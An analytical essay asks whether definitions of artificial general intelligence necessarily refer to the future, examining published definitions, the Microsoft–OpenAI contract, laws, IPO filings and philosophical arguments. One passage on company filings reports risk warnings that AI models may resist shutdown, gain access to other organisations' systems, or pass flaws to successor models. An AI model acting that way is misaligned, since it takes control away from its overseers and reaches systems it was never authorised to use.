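# Do definitions of artificial general intelligence necessarily refer to the future?

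## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability at about the human level or above. It contrasts with narrow AI, which does one kind of task, such as playing chess or translating text. Researchers have proposed many definitions of AGI, which differ on how broad and how high the ability must be and which people it is compared with. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies say they aim to build AGI.

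Reference works usually describe AGI as something that does not exist. IBM's explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024, updated July 2026) calls it "a hypothetical stage in the development of machine learning". *Artificial general intelligence*, an entry from the engineering professional body IEEE, classes it as "a research objective rather than an existing technology".

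Other people think AGI is already here. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego reports that four scholars there count current large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records both remarks and notes that neither man gave a definition. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* uses both ways of talking in one sentence, reporting the company's claim that the AGI era has begun and then explaining AGI as "a hypothetical scenario".

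If AGI is by definition in the future, then Huang and the San Diego scholars contradict themselves when they say it already exists. If the definition leaves the date open, they have made a factual claim, which may be right or wrong. It is also possible that the two camps mean different things by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the example of a dispute in 2023, when a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in one of the most advanced models of the time. The disputants largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Differences of meaning probably do not account for everything, though. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that people with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come, even when they use the same definition. Their RAND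 study, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, was mostly drafted by language models and then checked by researchers.

### Four senses in which AGI might refer to the future

The statement that AGI refers to the future can mean four things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Saying that a definition of AGI refers to the future may mean only that it contains a word such as "hypothetical" or "future". A road map may mark a bypass as "planned" and drop the word once the bypass opens, but it is still the same road. "Hypothetical" commits a writer to even less than "planned" does, since it means only that nobody has established that the thing exists. Some definitions omit it. One version of Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* describes AGI simply as AI that does as well as people or better on a wide range of cognitive tasks. EBSCO's *Artificial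 general intelligence (AGI)* includes the word and adds that AGI did not yet exist "as of 2023", a claim about a particular year that can go out of date.

Hardly anyone who calls AGI hypothetical can mean that being hypothetical is a condition every AGI has to meet. If it were, a machine that met all the other conditions would stop being AGI when its makers switched it on, and the companies that say they are building AGI would be attempting something impossible.

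A second possibility is that the definition sets a fixed threshold, a standard that stays the same as AI improves, and that no system had met it when the definition was written. Similarly, a child who is too short for a fairground ride this summer may be tall enough next summer, even though the height requirement hasn't changed. Under such a definition, AGI was in the future at the time of writing because of what systems could do then. Finding out whether it is still in the future requires examining current systems.

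Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, appears to use the word in this way. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he still places AGI in the future and thinks current systems fall short because they do not keep learning from new experience, lose track of information over long tasks, and reason unevenly. Someone who thought an existing system had overcome these limitations could argue the point with him on the evidence.

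A moving threshold, by contrast, is a standard set by what current AI cannot do, so it rises as AI improves. If AGI means whatever machines cannot yet do, no existing system can be AGI, however capable it is. Only this sense makes AGI necessarily future. It also implies that AGI will never arrive, which is a stronger claim than most people who call AGI hypothetical would want to make.

Some evidence suggests that people have behaved as if the threshold moved. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, writes that with each advance, from chess and Go programs to chatbots, the field redrew the boundary between machine and human to keep the two apart. The same complaint appears in the headline of Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. But repeatedly replacing a definition is different from having a definition with a moving threshold.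 If a critic sets a harder standard after a machine meets the first, both standards were fixed, and it is fair to hold the critic to the first. A definition necessarily refers to the future only if it mentions the limits of current AI.

Finally, a system may meet a definition before anyone can verify that it does. A roof sold as lasting thirty years may be that good when it is installed, but the owner needs thirty years to be sure. Similarly, if a definition of AGI required a system to be able to do a job reliably for several years, a system might qualify on its first day, but people would need those years to confirm it.

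Outcome definitions, which define AGI by its effects on the economy or society, take longer to satisfy because a system has no effects until people use it, and those effects take time. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This seems to describe ability, but Bergmann and Downie point out that the stress on economic value implies that an ability counts only once somebody puts it to use. On that reading, law or public distaste could keep a sufficiently able machine from being AGI for years. Morris and colleagues took the opposite view in a 2023 framework, described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests. They argued that deployment should not be a criterion, because the obstacles to it may be legal or ethical and unrelated to what the system can do. Sarma and colleagues address the difficulty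 by separating capability, deployment and the transformation of society, which may come at different dates.

Even an outcome definition does not put AGI permanently in the future, because once the effects have happened, AGI is present or past. Slow verification does not show that AGI is still to come, either. When Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract in October 2025, they agreed that a panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, Scientific American reported. This arrangement makes sense only if AGI can exist before the panel confirms it.

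### Kinds of system

IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* illustrates narrow AI with the standard example of a program that can beat the world chess champion but cannot play checkers. General AI can take on many kinds of task, including ones that its makers did not prepare it for. The breadth of a system's abilities is separate from how good they are. Musser's examples are pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but could barely put a sentence together. Definitions of AGI normally require both breadth and a level of performance, so two people can agree that a system is general and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

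Breadth also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* describes a scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) with five levels of generality, the highest of which covers every human cognitive task in every domain. They proposed it because they thought Morris and colleagues were wrong to sort systems into only "narrow" and "general". Someone still has to decide where AGI begins on such a scale, and test results cannot determine that point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses no such threshold. Its subject is "general-purpose AI", meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and the term plainly applies to products that people use now.

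A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word of a passage. It answers a question by predicting one word (or a piece of one), adding it to the text, and repeating this until the answer is complete. People who agree about how such a program works still disagree about whether to call it narrow or general. Bergmann and Downie regard GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, as confined to functions close to its main task of predicting words. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that predicting words is a special task because doing it well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world, and that the range of things one can ask of the model is therefore open-ended.

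An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser and making decisions along the way, whereas a chatbot replies and waits for the next message. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes agents by their ability to act, with direct effects on their surroundings and the systems they connect to. Some definitions of AGI depend on this distinction. OpenAI's definition requires "highly autonomous" systems, so a model that only answered questions would not meet it, however good its answers were.

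### Tests, comparisons and forecasts

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare one system with another or with people. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is a benchmark for agents. It puts an agent into an unfamiliar environment without instructions in words. The agent has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

The score depends partly on the harness, the software around the model during the test, which fixes its memory, tools and number of attempts. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Live Science reports the objection that rival developers cannot use the second harness. If a definition of AGI required 90% on this benchmark, Astra would meet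 that requirement with the second harness but not with the standard one. Anyone who proposes a threshold therefore has to say whether the "system" under test is the model alone or the model with particular software.

"Human level" is similarly incomplete. Bergmann and Downie ask of definitions that mention all the cognitive tasks people can do, "which tasks? Which people?" The comparison class, meaning the people a system is measured against, might be typical adults, skilled workers or the best experts in each field. A system that drafts contracts better than most adults may do it much worse than a good lawyer. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues for giving up "human-level intelligence" as a theoretical definition, since people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare them. That seems too strong for practical purposes, because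 naming a group and a list of tasks gives a fixed threshold, though a somewhat arbitrary one.

However, access to tools can make a definition's threshold move. Suppose the machine must outperform skilled workers who have the best software available, including AI. These workers can hand the whole job to the AI, so they need never do worse than it does alone. The threshold therefore rises as AI improves, even though nothing in the definition's wording mentions the future.

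In discussions of AI, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a defined level. It may be a single date or a probability for each year. Timelines can change quickly. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025, spoke of around 2030 the following May, and has since moved to 2028 or 2029.

A single forecaster's median is the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A group's median is often the middle answer when the answers are put in order, though some surveys combine the members' probabilities and report the year by which the combined probability reaches 50%. In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the survey's term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human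 workers. The other 50% covers every later date and the possibility that HLMI never arrives, so the forecast does not mean that the researchers expected HLMI in 2047. The forecast is also three years old, and HLMI is a stricter standard than many definitions of AGI.

The wording of published definitions and philosophical arguments about the concept can show whether the threshold for AGI moves, and so whether AGI has to lie in the future. Tests of present systems and arguments that AGI has arrived can show whether any system already meets a fixed threshold. Forecasts and the record on risks can show how much the choice of definition changes the expected date of AGI or the order in which dangers appear.

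## What written definitions say about time

A definition with a fixed threshold doesn't necessarily put AGI in the future. If a system met all its conditions tomorrow, the conditions could stay the same, and only a label such as "hypothetical" or "not yet achieved" would have to be removed. A definition with a moving threshold does necessarily put AGI in the future, because no system could meet its conditions.

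### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in "Nanotechnology and International Security", a paper Mark Gubrud wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology in November 1997. Gubrud was concerned with what would happen to relations between states if machines took over arms production and military operations. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace human intelligence in nearly any part of industrial or military work.

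Gubrud was writing about machines that he thought engineers might one day build, but that expectation is part of his surrounding argument, not his definition. The definition describes a kind of machine, and he could have left it unchanged if somebody had built one in 1998. One of its conditions looks odd now, because a system that did all the work but was simpler than a brain would fail it. Later authors mostly dropped any comparison with the brain's complexity.

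Around 2002 other researchers coined the term again, apparently without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a collection of papers on AI with broad abilities, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Bergmann and Downie credit the book, published in 2007, with popularizing the term. They quote Goertzel's description of a machine that, like a person, can deal with general problems "in a non-domain-restricted way".

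This group wanted a name that would distinguish its work from most AI research of the time, which dealt with single kinds of task. AGI therefore came to name a research aim as well as a kind of machine, so people could work "on AGI" in 2002 without having built one. The IEEE entry's description of AGI as a research objective fits this use. But calling something an objective describes people's relation to it rather than the thing itself. Landing on the Moon was an objective until July 1969, and the definition of a Moon landing didn't change when people achieved it.

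A forecast is easy to separate from the standard it mentions. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". The forecast had failed by 1985, but definitions written decades later use the same standard with small changes.

Some of the early definitions contain no threshold. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Pei Wang, whom Bergmann and Downie also quote, described it as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system can have more or less of either ability, so anyone who wants a definition of AGI from these ideas has to add a threshold, and any claim about the date AGI is reached will depend on the threshold they choose.

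### What the main definitions require

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by superior performance at "most economically valuable work", and this definition does not mention time. It would need no rewording if a system met it tomorrow. However, the work that people pay for changes. In 1800 most workers in most countries farmed, and machines now outperform people at much of what those workers did. The charter's threshold is fixed if it refers to the work of 2018, but progress in AI can raise the threshold if it refers to whatever work is valuable when a system is assessed. Once software does a task for almost nothing, the task brings in little money, so the work that counts as valuable increasingly consists of things that machines do badly.

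On the second reading, the charter's threshold would behave somewhat like a moving one, even though the wording does not mention the limits of AI. It probably would not put AGI permanently in the future, because a service can be cheap and still valuable, as clean tap water is, and because a system that outperformed people at every task would qualify however the tasks were weighted. Changes in the value of work could delay a system from meeting the charter's definition, perhaps for a long time, but could not make it impossible.

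Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, avoided this ambiguity when he explained the term "transformative AI" in 2016. Roughly, he meant AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added more specific descriptions, any one of which would be enough:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
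- AI that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that "currently (in 2016)" made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other AI technology that became the main driver of such a transition.

The phrase "currently (in 2016)" ties the threshold for transformative AI to the jobs of 2016, so later changes in the economy cannot raise it. The phrase refers to time, but it does not place transformative AI in the future.

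Transformative AI differs from AGI because a narrow system could be transformative if its effects were large enough, and a very general one might not be if people hardly used it. The term is also defined by outcomes, so whether a system qualifies now depends on later events. Nobody could have known in June 1914 that the assassination at Sarajevo would lead to a world war. Similarly, a system that people use today might turn out to have set off a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, and they might be unable to tell until the transition was well under way. A stricter reading would be that the system becomes transformative only when the effects occur. On either reading, the term can come to apply to an existing system.

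*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sorts systems by performance. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The paper's table marks the competent level and those above it "not yet achieved", but this note is separate from the description of each level. If a system became competent, the researchers could replace the note with the system's name without changing the description. They had already listed ChatGPT at the lowest level, "emerging" AGI.

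That framework also shows how one text can support both ways of talking about AGI. Its title refers to a path to AGI, which suggests that AGI is still ahead, but its lowest level is called "emerging AGI" and has existing products as examples. Readers who accept all of the paper's findings about ChatGPT could therefore disagree about whether AGI existed in 2023, depending on whether they count emerging AGI as AGI or start at the competent level.

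In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues require an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They use a set of tests to score existing systems against this standard, which would be pointless if the standard rose with every new system. What counts as a good education changes over the decades, so the threshold may drift a little, but the definition does not tie that drift to what machines can do.

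The word "hypothetical" tends to appear in reference works. Bergmann and Downie's explainer for IBM defines AGI as a hypothetical stage in which a system "can match or exceed the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task". Without "hypothetical", this would be close to the version of Wikipedia's definition mentioned earlier, except that it requires ability at any task rather than a wide range of tasks. The explainer also describes AGI as requiring models of "unprecedented" sophistication. That word would be out of date as soon as such a model existed, but the model would be no less capable.

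Bergmann and Downie do not seem to treat "hypothetical" as one of the conditions. They report the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig that advanced language models are already AGI. If AGI had to be hypothetical, that view would contradict itself, and they could have rejected it for that reason alone. Instead they object to the models' performance, arguing for example that a model that writes unreliable code is not good enough at coding, or that language models lack persistent memory and cannot plan well. Those objections assume that a better model might qualify.

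Newspapers often define AGI without mentioning time. The Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) describes it as "a broadly capable computer system that is smarter than humans at all cognitive work". Only the rest of the sentence, which is about companies raising billions of dollars to build AGI, makes clear that it doesn't exist yet. The article also sets a much higher standard than OpenAI's charter does, since a system could outperform people at most valuable work and still be worse at some cognitive tasks.

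Some proposed standards could take a long time to verify. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggested giving a system $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn the money into $1 million. He offered this as a test of "artificial capable intelligence", but no system could pass a similar test of AGI until it had made the money. Standards that require consciousness would be even harder to verify. Bergmann and Downie note that some researchers tie AGI to consciousness or self-awareness, and that philosophers have argued for decades about whether a program can understand anything. A conscious machine could therefore exist while experts still disagreed about whether it was conscious.

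The table applies the same questions to the definitions discussed above.

| Definition | Threshold | Comparison class | Word about time | Sense in which AGI was future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud (1997), "advanced" AGI | Rivals the brain; usable in nearly all industrial and military work | The human brain and human workers | None | Fixed threshold, unmet |
| Goertzel (2007) | Solves general problems across domains | Humans in general | None | Fixed but vague threshold, unmet |
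| Karnofsky (2016), transformative AI | Causes a transition like the industrial revolution | For one of the specific descriptions, workers of 2016 | "Currently (in 2016)" | Fixed but rough threshold; slow to verify |
| OpenAI charter (2018) | Outperforms at most economically valuable work | Humans in general | None | Fixed threshold if the work is that of 2018; otherwise it may rise |
| Morris and colleagues (2023), competent AGI | At least the median on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Skilled adults | "Not yet achieved", as a separate note | Fixed threshold, unmet; label |
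| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Matches versatility and proficiency | A well-educated adult | None | Fixed threshold, unmet |
| Bergmann and Downie (updated 2026) | Matches or exceeds across any task | Humans in general | "Hypothetical" | Label; fixed threshold, unmet |
| Wikipedia, version without "hypothetical" | As good or better on a wide range of cognitive tasks | Humans in general | None | Fixed threshold |

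"Unmet" in the table records how the authors saw the systems of their time. If a system qualified, only Morris and colleagues' note and the IBM explainer's word "hypothetical" would clearly need removing, and the conditions in both definitions would still apply. None of the definitions sets its threshold by what AI cannot do. They are not a random sample, though, but among those that other writers quote most often. Nearly all their authors wanted to build AGI, plan for it or measure progress towards it, so they had a reason to choose a standard that a machine could one day meet. Someone who doubts that machines can ever be intelligent has less reason to write such a definition.

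### The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft

Unlike an encyclopedia entry, the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft required someone to decide whether a particular system was AGI. After Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, the companies agreed that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would not extend to AGI. OpenAI's public account of its structure in 2023 repeated the charter's definition, gave the board the power to decide when the company had attained AGI, and limited Microsoft's licence to "pre-AGI technology".

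The commentator Siegler writes that the clause gave OpenAI power over Microsoft, because OpenAI could withdraw its technology if it achieved AGI. The clause would have given OpenAI no such power if that condition could never be met, so both companies were evidently treating AGI as something that might exist during the life of the contract. But the charter's wording left much open, including which work to count and how much better than people the system had to be, and OpenAI stood to gain from a particular answer to the question its own board was judging.

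The companies may have tried to make the condition more exact by tying it to profits. According to a December 2024 TechCrunch article cited by METR, "Microsoft and OpenAI Have a Financial Definition of AGI", they agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems capable of generating at least $100 billion in profits. The article drew on reporting by *The Information*. The figure does not appear in OpenAI's October 2025 announcement of the revised terms or in Microsoft's April 2026 announcement.

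If the report is right, the threshold was fixed and had little to do with intelligence. A narrow system might pass by discovering very profitable drugs, and a system that could do every job might fail if its owner gave it away. The result would also depend on whether "capable of generating" meant that OpenAI had to earn the money or only show that it could. Earning it would have taken a while. The Los Angeles Times reported in June 2026 that OpenAI was not close to profitability, although the company had put its revenue at $2 billion a month in March.

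The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI already had fixed dates as well as the AGI condition. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that the main parts of the partnership, including its access to OpenAI's intellectual property and the sharing of revenue, would continue for the length of the contract, through 2030. In October the companies revised the agreement and published matching summaries. The revision added an expert panel, which Microsoft (2025) described as independent, so OpenAI would no longer decide alone whether AGI had been reached. The fuller summary, by OpenAI (2025), contains neither a definition of AGI nor the criteria for the panel to apply.

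Under the October terms, some provisions depended on AGI itself, some on OpenAI declaring it and some on the panel verifying it. "Until" AGI, Microsoft's cloud computing service, Azure, would remain the exclusive host of the interface that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. Microsoft could now develop AGI on its own, but limits on computing power would apply if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end on verification or after 2030, whichever came first.

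Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and include "models post-AGI", with safety guardrails. The agreement therefore treated AGI as a possible event and covered the time both before and after it. The 2030 limit on research rights protected OpenAI if AGI did not arrive or the panel never verified it.

Six months later the companies replaced most of this with dates. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would continue through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* gives the same terms. Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud services and could now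 offer all its products through any provider.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone, and Siegler agrees that a date has replaced it. The companies' wording supports this but does not state it outright. Microsoft's announcement does not mention AGI, the panel or the rights to research methods. The phrase "independent of technology progress" clearly removes AGI as the event that stops the revenue share, and the published terms contain no AGI exception to the fixed licence.

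The change is weak evidence about the arrival of AGI. Siegler finds it hard to tell whether the date of 2032 reflects a belief that AGI may not exist by then. Microsoft's stated reasons, simplicity and predictability, are enough to explain the change. Everyone will agree when 2032 has arrived, whereas the companies might have spent years disputing whether a system was AGI, with large payments depending on the answer. AGI was a poor trigger because its threshold was vague, which would have been just as troublesome if AGI had already existed.

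### Laws

The main laws on advanced AI use criteria that a developer can check. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines by their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. This definition doesn't require a model to match humans, so it covers models that were already on the market when the law passed. The Act imposes extra duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that create this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

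California's SB 53 of 2025 sets a higher threshold. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company can work out both figures from its own records, without a panel of experts. But the threshold depends on the computing power used to train a model rather than on the model's ability. As training methods improve, developers can get the same ability from fewer operations, so a capable model may fall below the threshold.

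The AI Act deals with this partly by letting the European Commission revise the number. It also defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. That standard rises as AI improves, but it can never exclude every existing system, because the most advanced models always meet it. A definition can therefore keep pace with technology without referring to the future. To refer necessarily to future systems, it would have to require more than the best existing model can do.

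Laws sometimes mention AGI in provisions where nobody has to decide whether it exists. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, whose subjects include technologies that could lead to AGI. A committee can study that possibility with a rougher idea of what AGI is than a regulator would need to fine a company.

### Company filings and everyday use

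Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about their business and its risks. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI filed its draft registration confidentially in June 2026, so the public could not see from the filing how the company describes AGI to regulators. The Chinese AI companies Zhipu and MiniMax had published their prospectuses before listing in Hong Kong in January. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* compares the two and finds that each company pictures AGI in a way that suits its own products.

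Zhipu, which sells access to language models, expects such models to be the main route to higher machine intelligence. It describes five stages of development, ending with self-perception and consciousness, and warns investors that it cannot guarantee reaching them. MiniMax, which makes video generators and a companion app, aims for AI that can perform "the full range of human intellectual tasks" and argues that the way to get there is to combine text with sound and images. A machine without consciousness could in principle meet that goal. The two prospectuses describe what each company hopes to build, but an investor could not use them to decide whether a rival's system was AGI.

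In its registration document of October 2026, Anthropic warns of very advanced AI by describing what such AI might do. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warns that models may resist being shut down, gain access to other organisations' systems or pass on flaws to the models they help to create. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies recursive self-improvement, in which AI produces better AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan. CBS News notes that AI does not yet have that ability. But an investor can take the warnings about shutdown and unauthorised access seriously without deciding whether any model counts as AGI.

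Published definitions are a poor guide to how people use the word in passing. TechNode's *Zhipu AI becomes the world’s first public company* (2026) describes Zhipu as the first listed company with "AGI foundation models" as its core business, and Zhipu was already selling those models. The same article mentions a new research division that fits the company's "long-term AGI roadmap", which places AGI some way off. The two phrases are compatible if an "AGI model" is one that a company builds in pursuit of AGI, much as a rocket can be called a Moon rocket before it has been to the Moon. But a reader could also take "AGI foundation models" to mean that Zhipu was already selling AGI.

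OpenAI's usage has shifted too. Raymond (2026), in *OpenAIが上場準備へ「すべての人にAGIを」*, reports on a plan that the company published on the day it announced its confidential filing. OpenAI divides its history into a first phase of research towards AGI, a second in which it brought products such as ChatGPT into use, and a third in which it wants to make advanced AI cheap and plentiful. One goal of this third phase is to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". AGI in this sense is something each person could have, like an electricity supply, rather than the single event that a panel would one day confirm under the contract with Microsoft. OpenAI could therefore promise to deliver it before any panel had verified that it existed.

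## Whether the concept itself requires a future

None of the definitions above requires AGI to be in the future, but a written definition can leave out part of what people mean by a word. People might use "AGI" so that nothing that exists could ever count. Several arguments point towards this, though the writers who make them mostly have other aims and don't draw that conclusion.

### The AI effect

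The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop regarding an ability as intelligent once a machine has it. Two well-known sayings express this idea, though their usual attributions may not be accurate.

Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the remark that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Tesler says on his website's *CV* page that his actual words, around 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

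The other saying is "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more", which writers credit to John McCarthy, who gave AI its name. The attribution is a good one, since Meyer writes in *John McCarthy*, an obituary of his former teacher, that he heard McCarthy say it. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reports finding no attribution to McCarthy before October 2011, the month McCarthy died. But O'Toole also found similar remarks going back to 1971, so McCarthy may have been repeating a common joke.

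McCarthy's saying is about what people call AI. Meyer gives the example of garbage collection, the automatic recovery of computer memory that a program no longer needs, which was once considered advanced AI and is now considered just an algorithm. An engineer can stop calling it AI and still think it is as clever as before. Tesler's saying, by contrast, is about intelligence itself. Tesler explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do is not intelligence.

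If "intelligence" really meant that, AGI would have a moving threshold, and no machine could ever meet it.

A more moderate version is that "AGI" means something well beyond the AI people are used to, and that what they are used to keeps changing. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about an article by the San Diego scholars, comes close to this view. It argues that people began to use "AI" for all sorts of machine learning, including neural networks, which they had not called AI in the 1990s. They then adopted "AGI" because they needed another word for something "distinct from and beyond ordinary AI".

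This history counts partly against the AI effect, because a working technology gained the name "AI" instead of losing it. It also leaves open what "ordinary AI" means. If it means the AI of the speaker's own time, AGI can never exist. If it means the AI that existed when researchers adopted the term "AGI", a system only needs to go well beyond the chess programs and speech recognisers of about 2000 to count as AGI.

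### A goal that recedes

Changes in the goal may matter more than changes in the label. Chess was a symbol of thinking until 1997, when IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Scientific American observes that chess then suddenly mattered less in discussions of intelligence. In the Turing test, a judge converses in text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The magazine adds that when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the test in 2025, the news attracted little attention. Hofstadter's explanation is that people reclassify such abilities as merely mechanical to keep humanity distinct. If he is right, both reactions came from the same wish for a difference between people and machines, and "AGI" might simply name whatever difference remains.

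In the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) mentions another way the goal might recede. Some definitions list the abilities a system must have, such as reasoning, planning, memory and social understanding, and critics can object that such a list is never complete. But a new item delays AGI only if existing systems lack that ability. And although nobody could write down everything ordinary people can do, a full list would not grow just because AI improves.

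The magazine's author also describes a friend's suggestion that most people in 1995 would have judged today's AI to have humanlike or even superhuman intelligence if they could have evaluated it. They might have changed their minds after using it for a month. But if the friend is right, humanlike AI is already here by the standard of 1995.

### A picture of the future

Some researchers study AGI more as a shared picture of the future that directs money and policy than as a kind of machine. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) count AGI and human-level AI among the dominant ways people imagine what AI could become.

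Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes "deep hype" from ordinary hype about a technology, which makes investors feel they must act quickly and often ends in disappointment. Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some unspecified later date, so the promise is nearly impossible to check now, and people can go on investing for much longer. On this account, AGI is a "sociotechnical fiction", an imagined thing that people make vivid through scenarios, prototypes and technical documents, and that others don't recognise as imaginary because it has the authority of science behind it. Vagueness helps to sustain the fiction because promoters can change what they are promising after a disappointment. It is harder to recover from the failure of a narrowly defined product such as insulin.

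One could argue from this that AGI has to be in the future. If the role of the term "AGI" is to attract money and attention to something that doesn't exist yet, no existing product can play that role. Whatever companies release would be called ordinary AI, and "AGI" would come to mean the next thing they promise.

But why people use a word is different from what the word describes. Victorian promoters sold shares in unbuilt railways, and the lines their companies finished were still railways. Belsunces Gonçalves gives "cloud computing" as an example of a metaphor that carries such a fiction, yet businesses now buy cloud computing every day. The charge that promoters overpromise also requires AGI to mean something a machine could be, because otherwise their products would have nothing to fall short of.

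The idea of AGI may not have to refer to the future to be useful. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that whoever fixes the definition of AGI decides when people can say that it has arrived, which can change company valuations and trigger or postpone regulation. A company might benefit from saying that AGI is coming or that it is here, depending on the company and the moment. Huang and Brockman, whose companies both depend on enthusiasm for AI, chose to say that it was here.

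Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further, denying that even "AI" refers to a coherent set of existing or near-future technologies. She studies it as an idea that people use to allocate resources and make sense of the world. If "AGI" is like this too, there may be no good answer to whether AGI is present or future, but that would not mean AGI is in the future.

### An essentially contested concept

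The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that competent speakers will never stop disagreeing about how to apply certain terms from politics, art and morality. These terms both describe and evaluate. Calling something a work of art is partly a way of praising it, so two critics can agree about every detail of a painting and still disagree about whether it is art.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that "intelligence" meets several of Gallie's conditions. Calling something intelligent praises it, the word covers many different abilities, new cases can change how people apply it, and rival users know that others apply it differently. The paper leaves open whether the concept meets all the conditions, in particular whether the rivals recognise a common exemplar. The human mind might serve as one, since nearly everyone in the debate accepts that people have general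 intelligence, but there is no agreed example of artificial general intelligence.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reach a similar view by treating AGI as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their definition of AGI, while Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to go into an average American home and make coffee. No experiment can settle whether making coffee belongs in the definition, because the question is partly about which abilities matter.

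If the disagreement can never end, nobody will ever establish to everyone's satisfaction whether AGI has arrived. That does not mean AGI will always lie in the future. People have long argued about which countries are really democracies, and few of them conclude that democracy does not exist yet.

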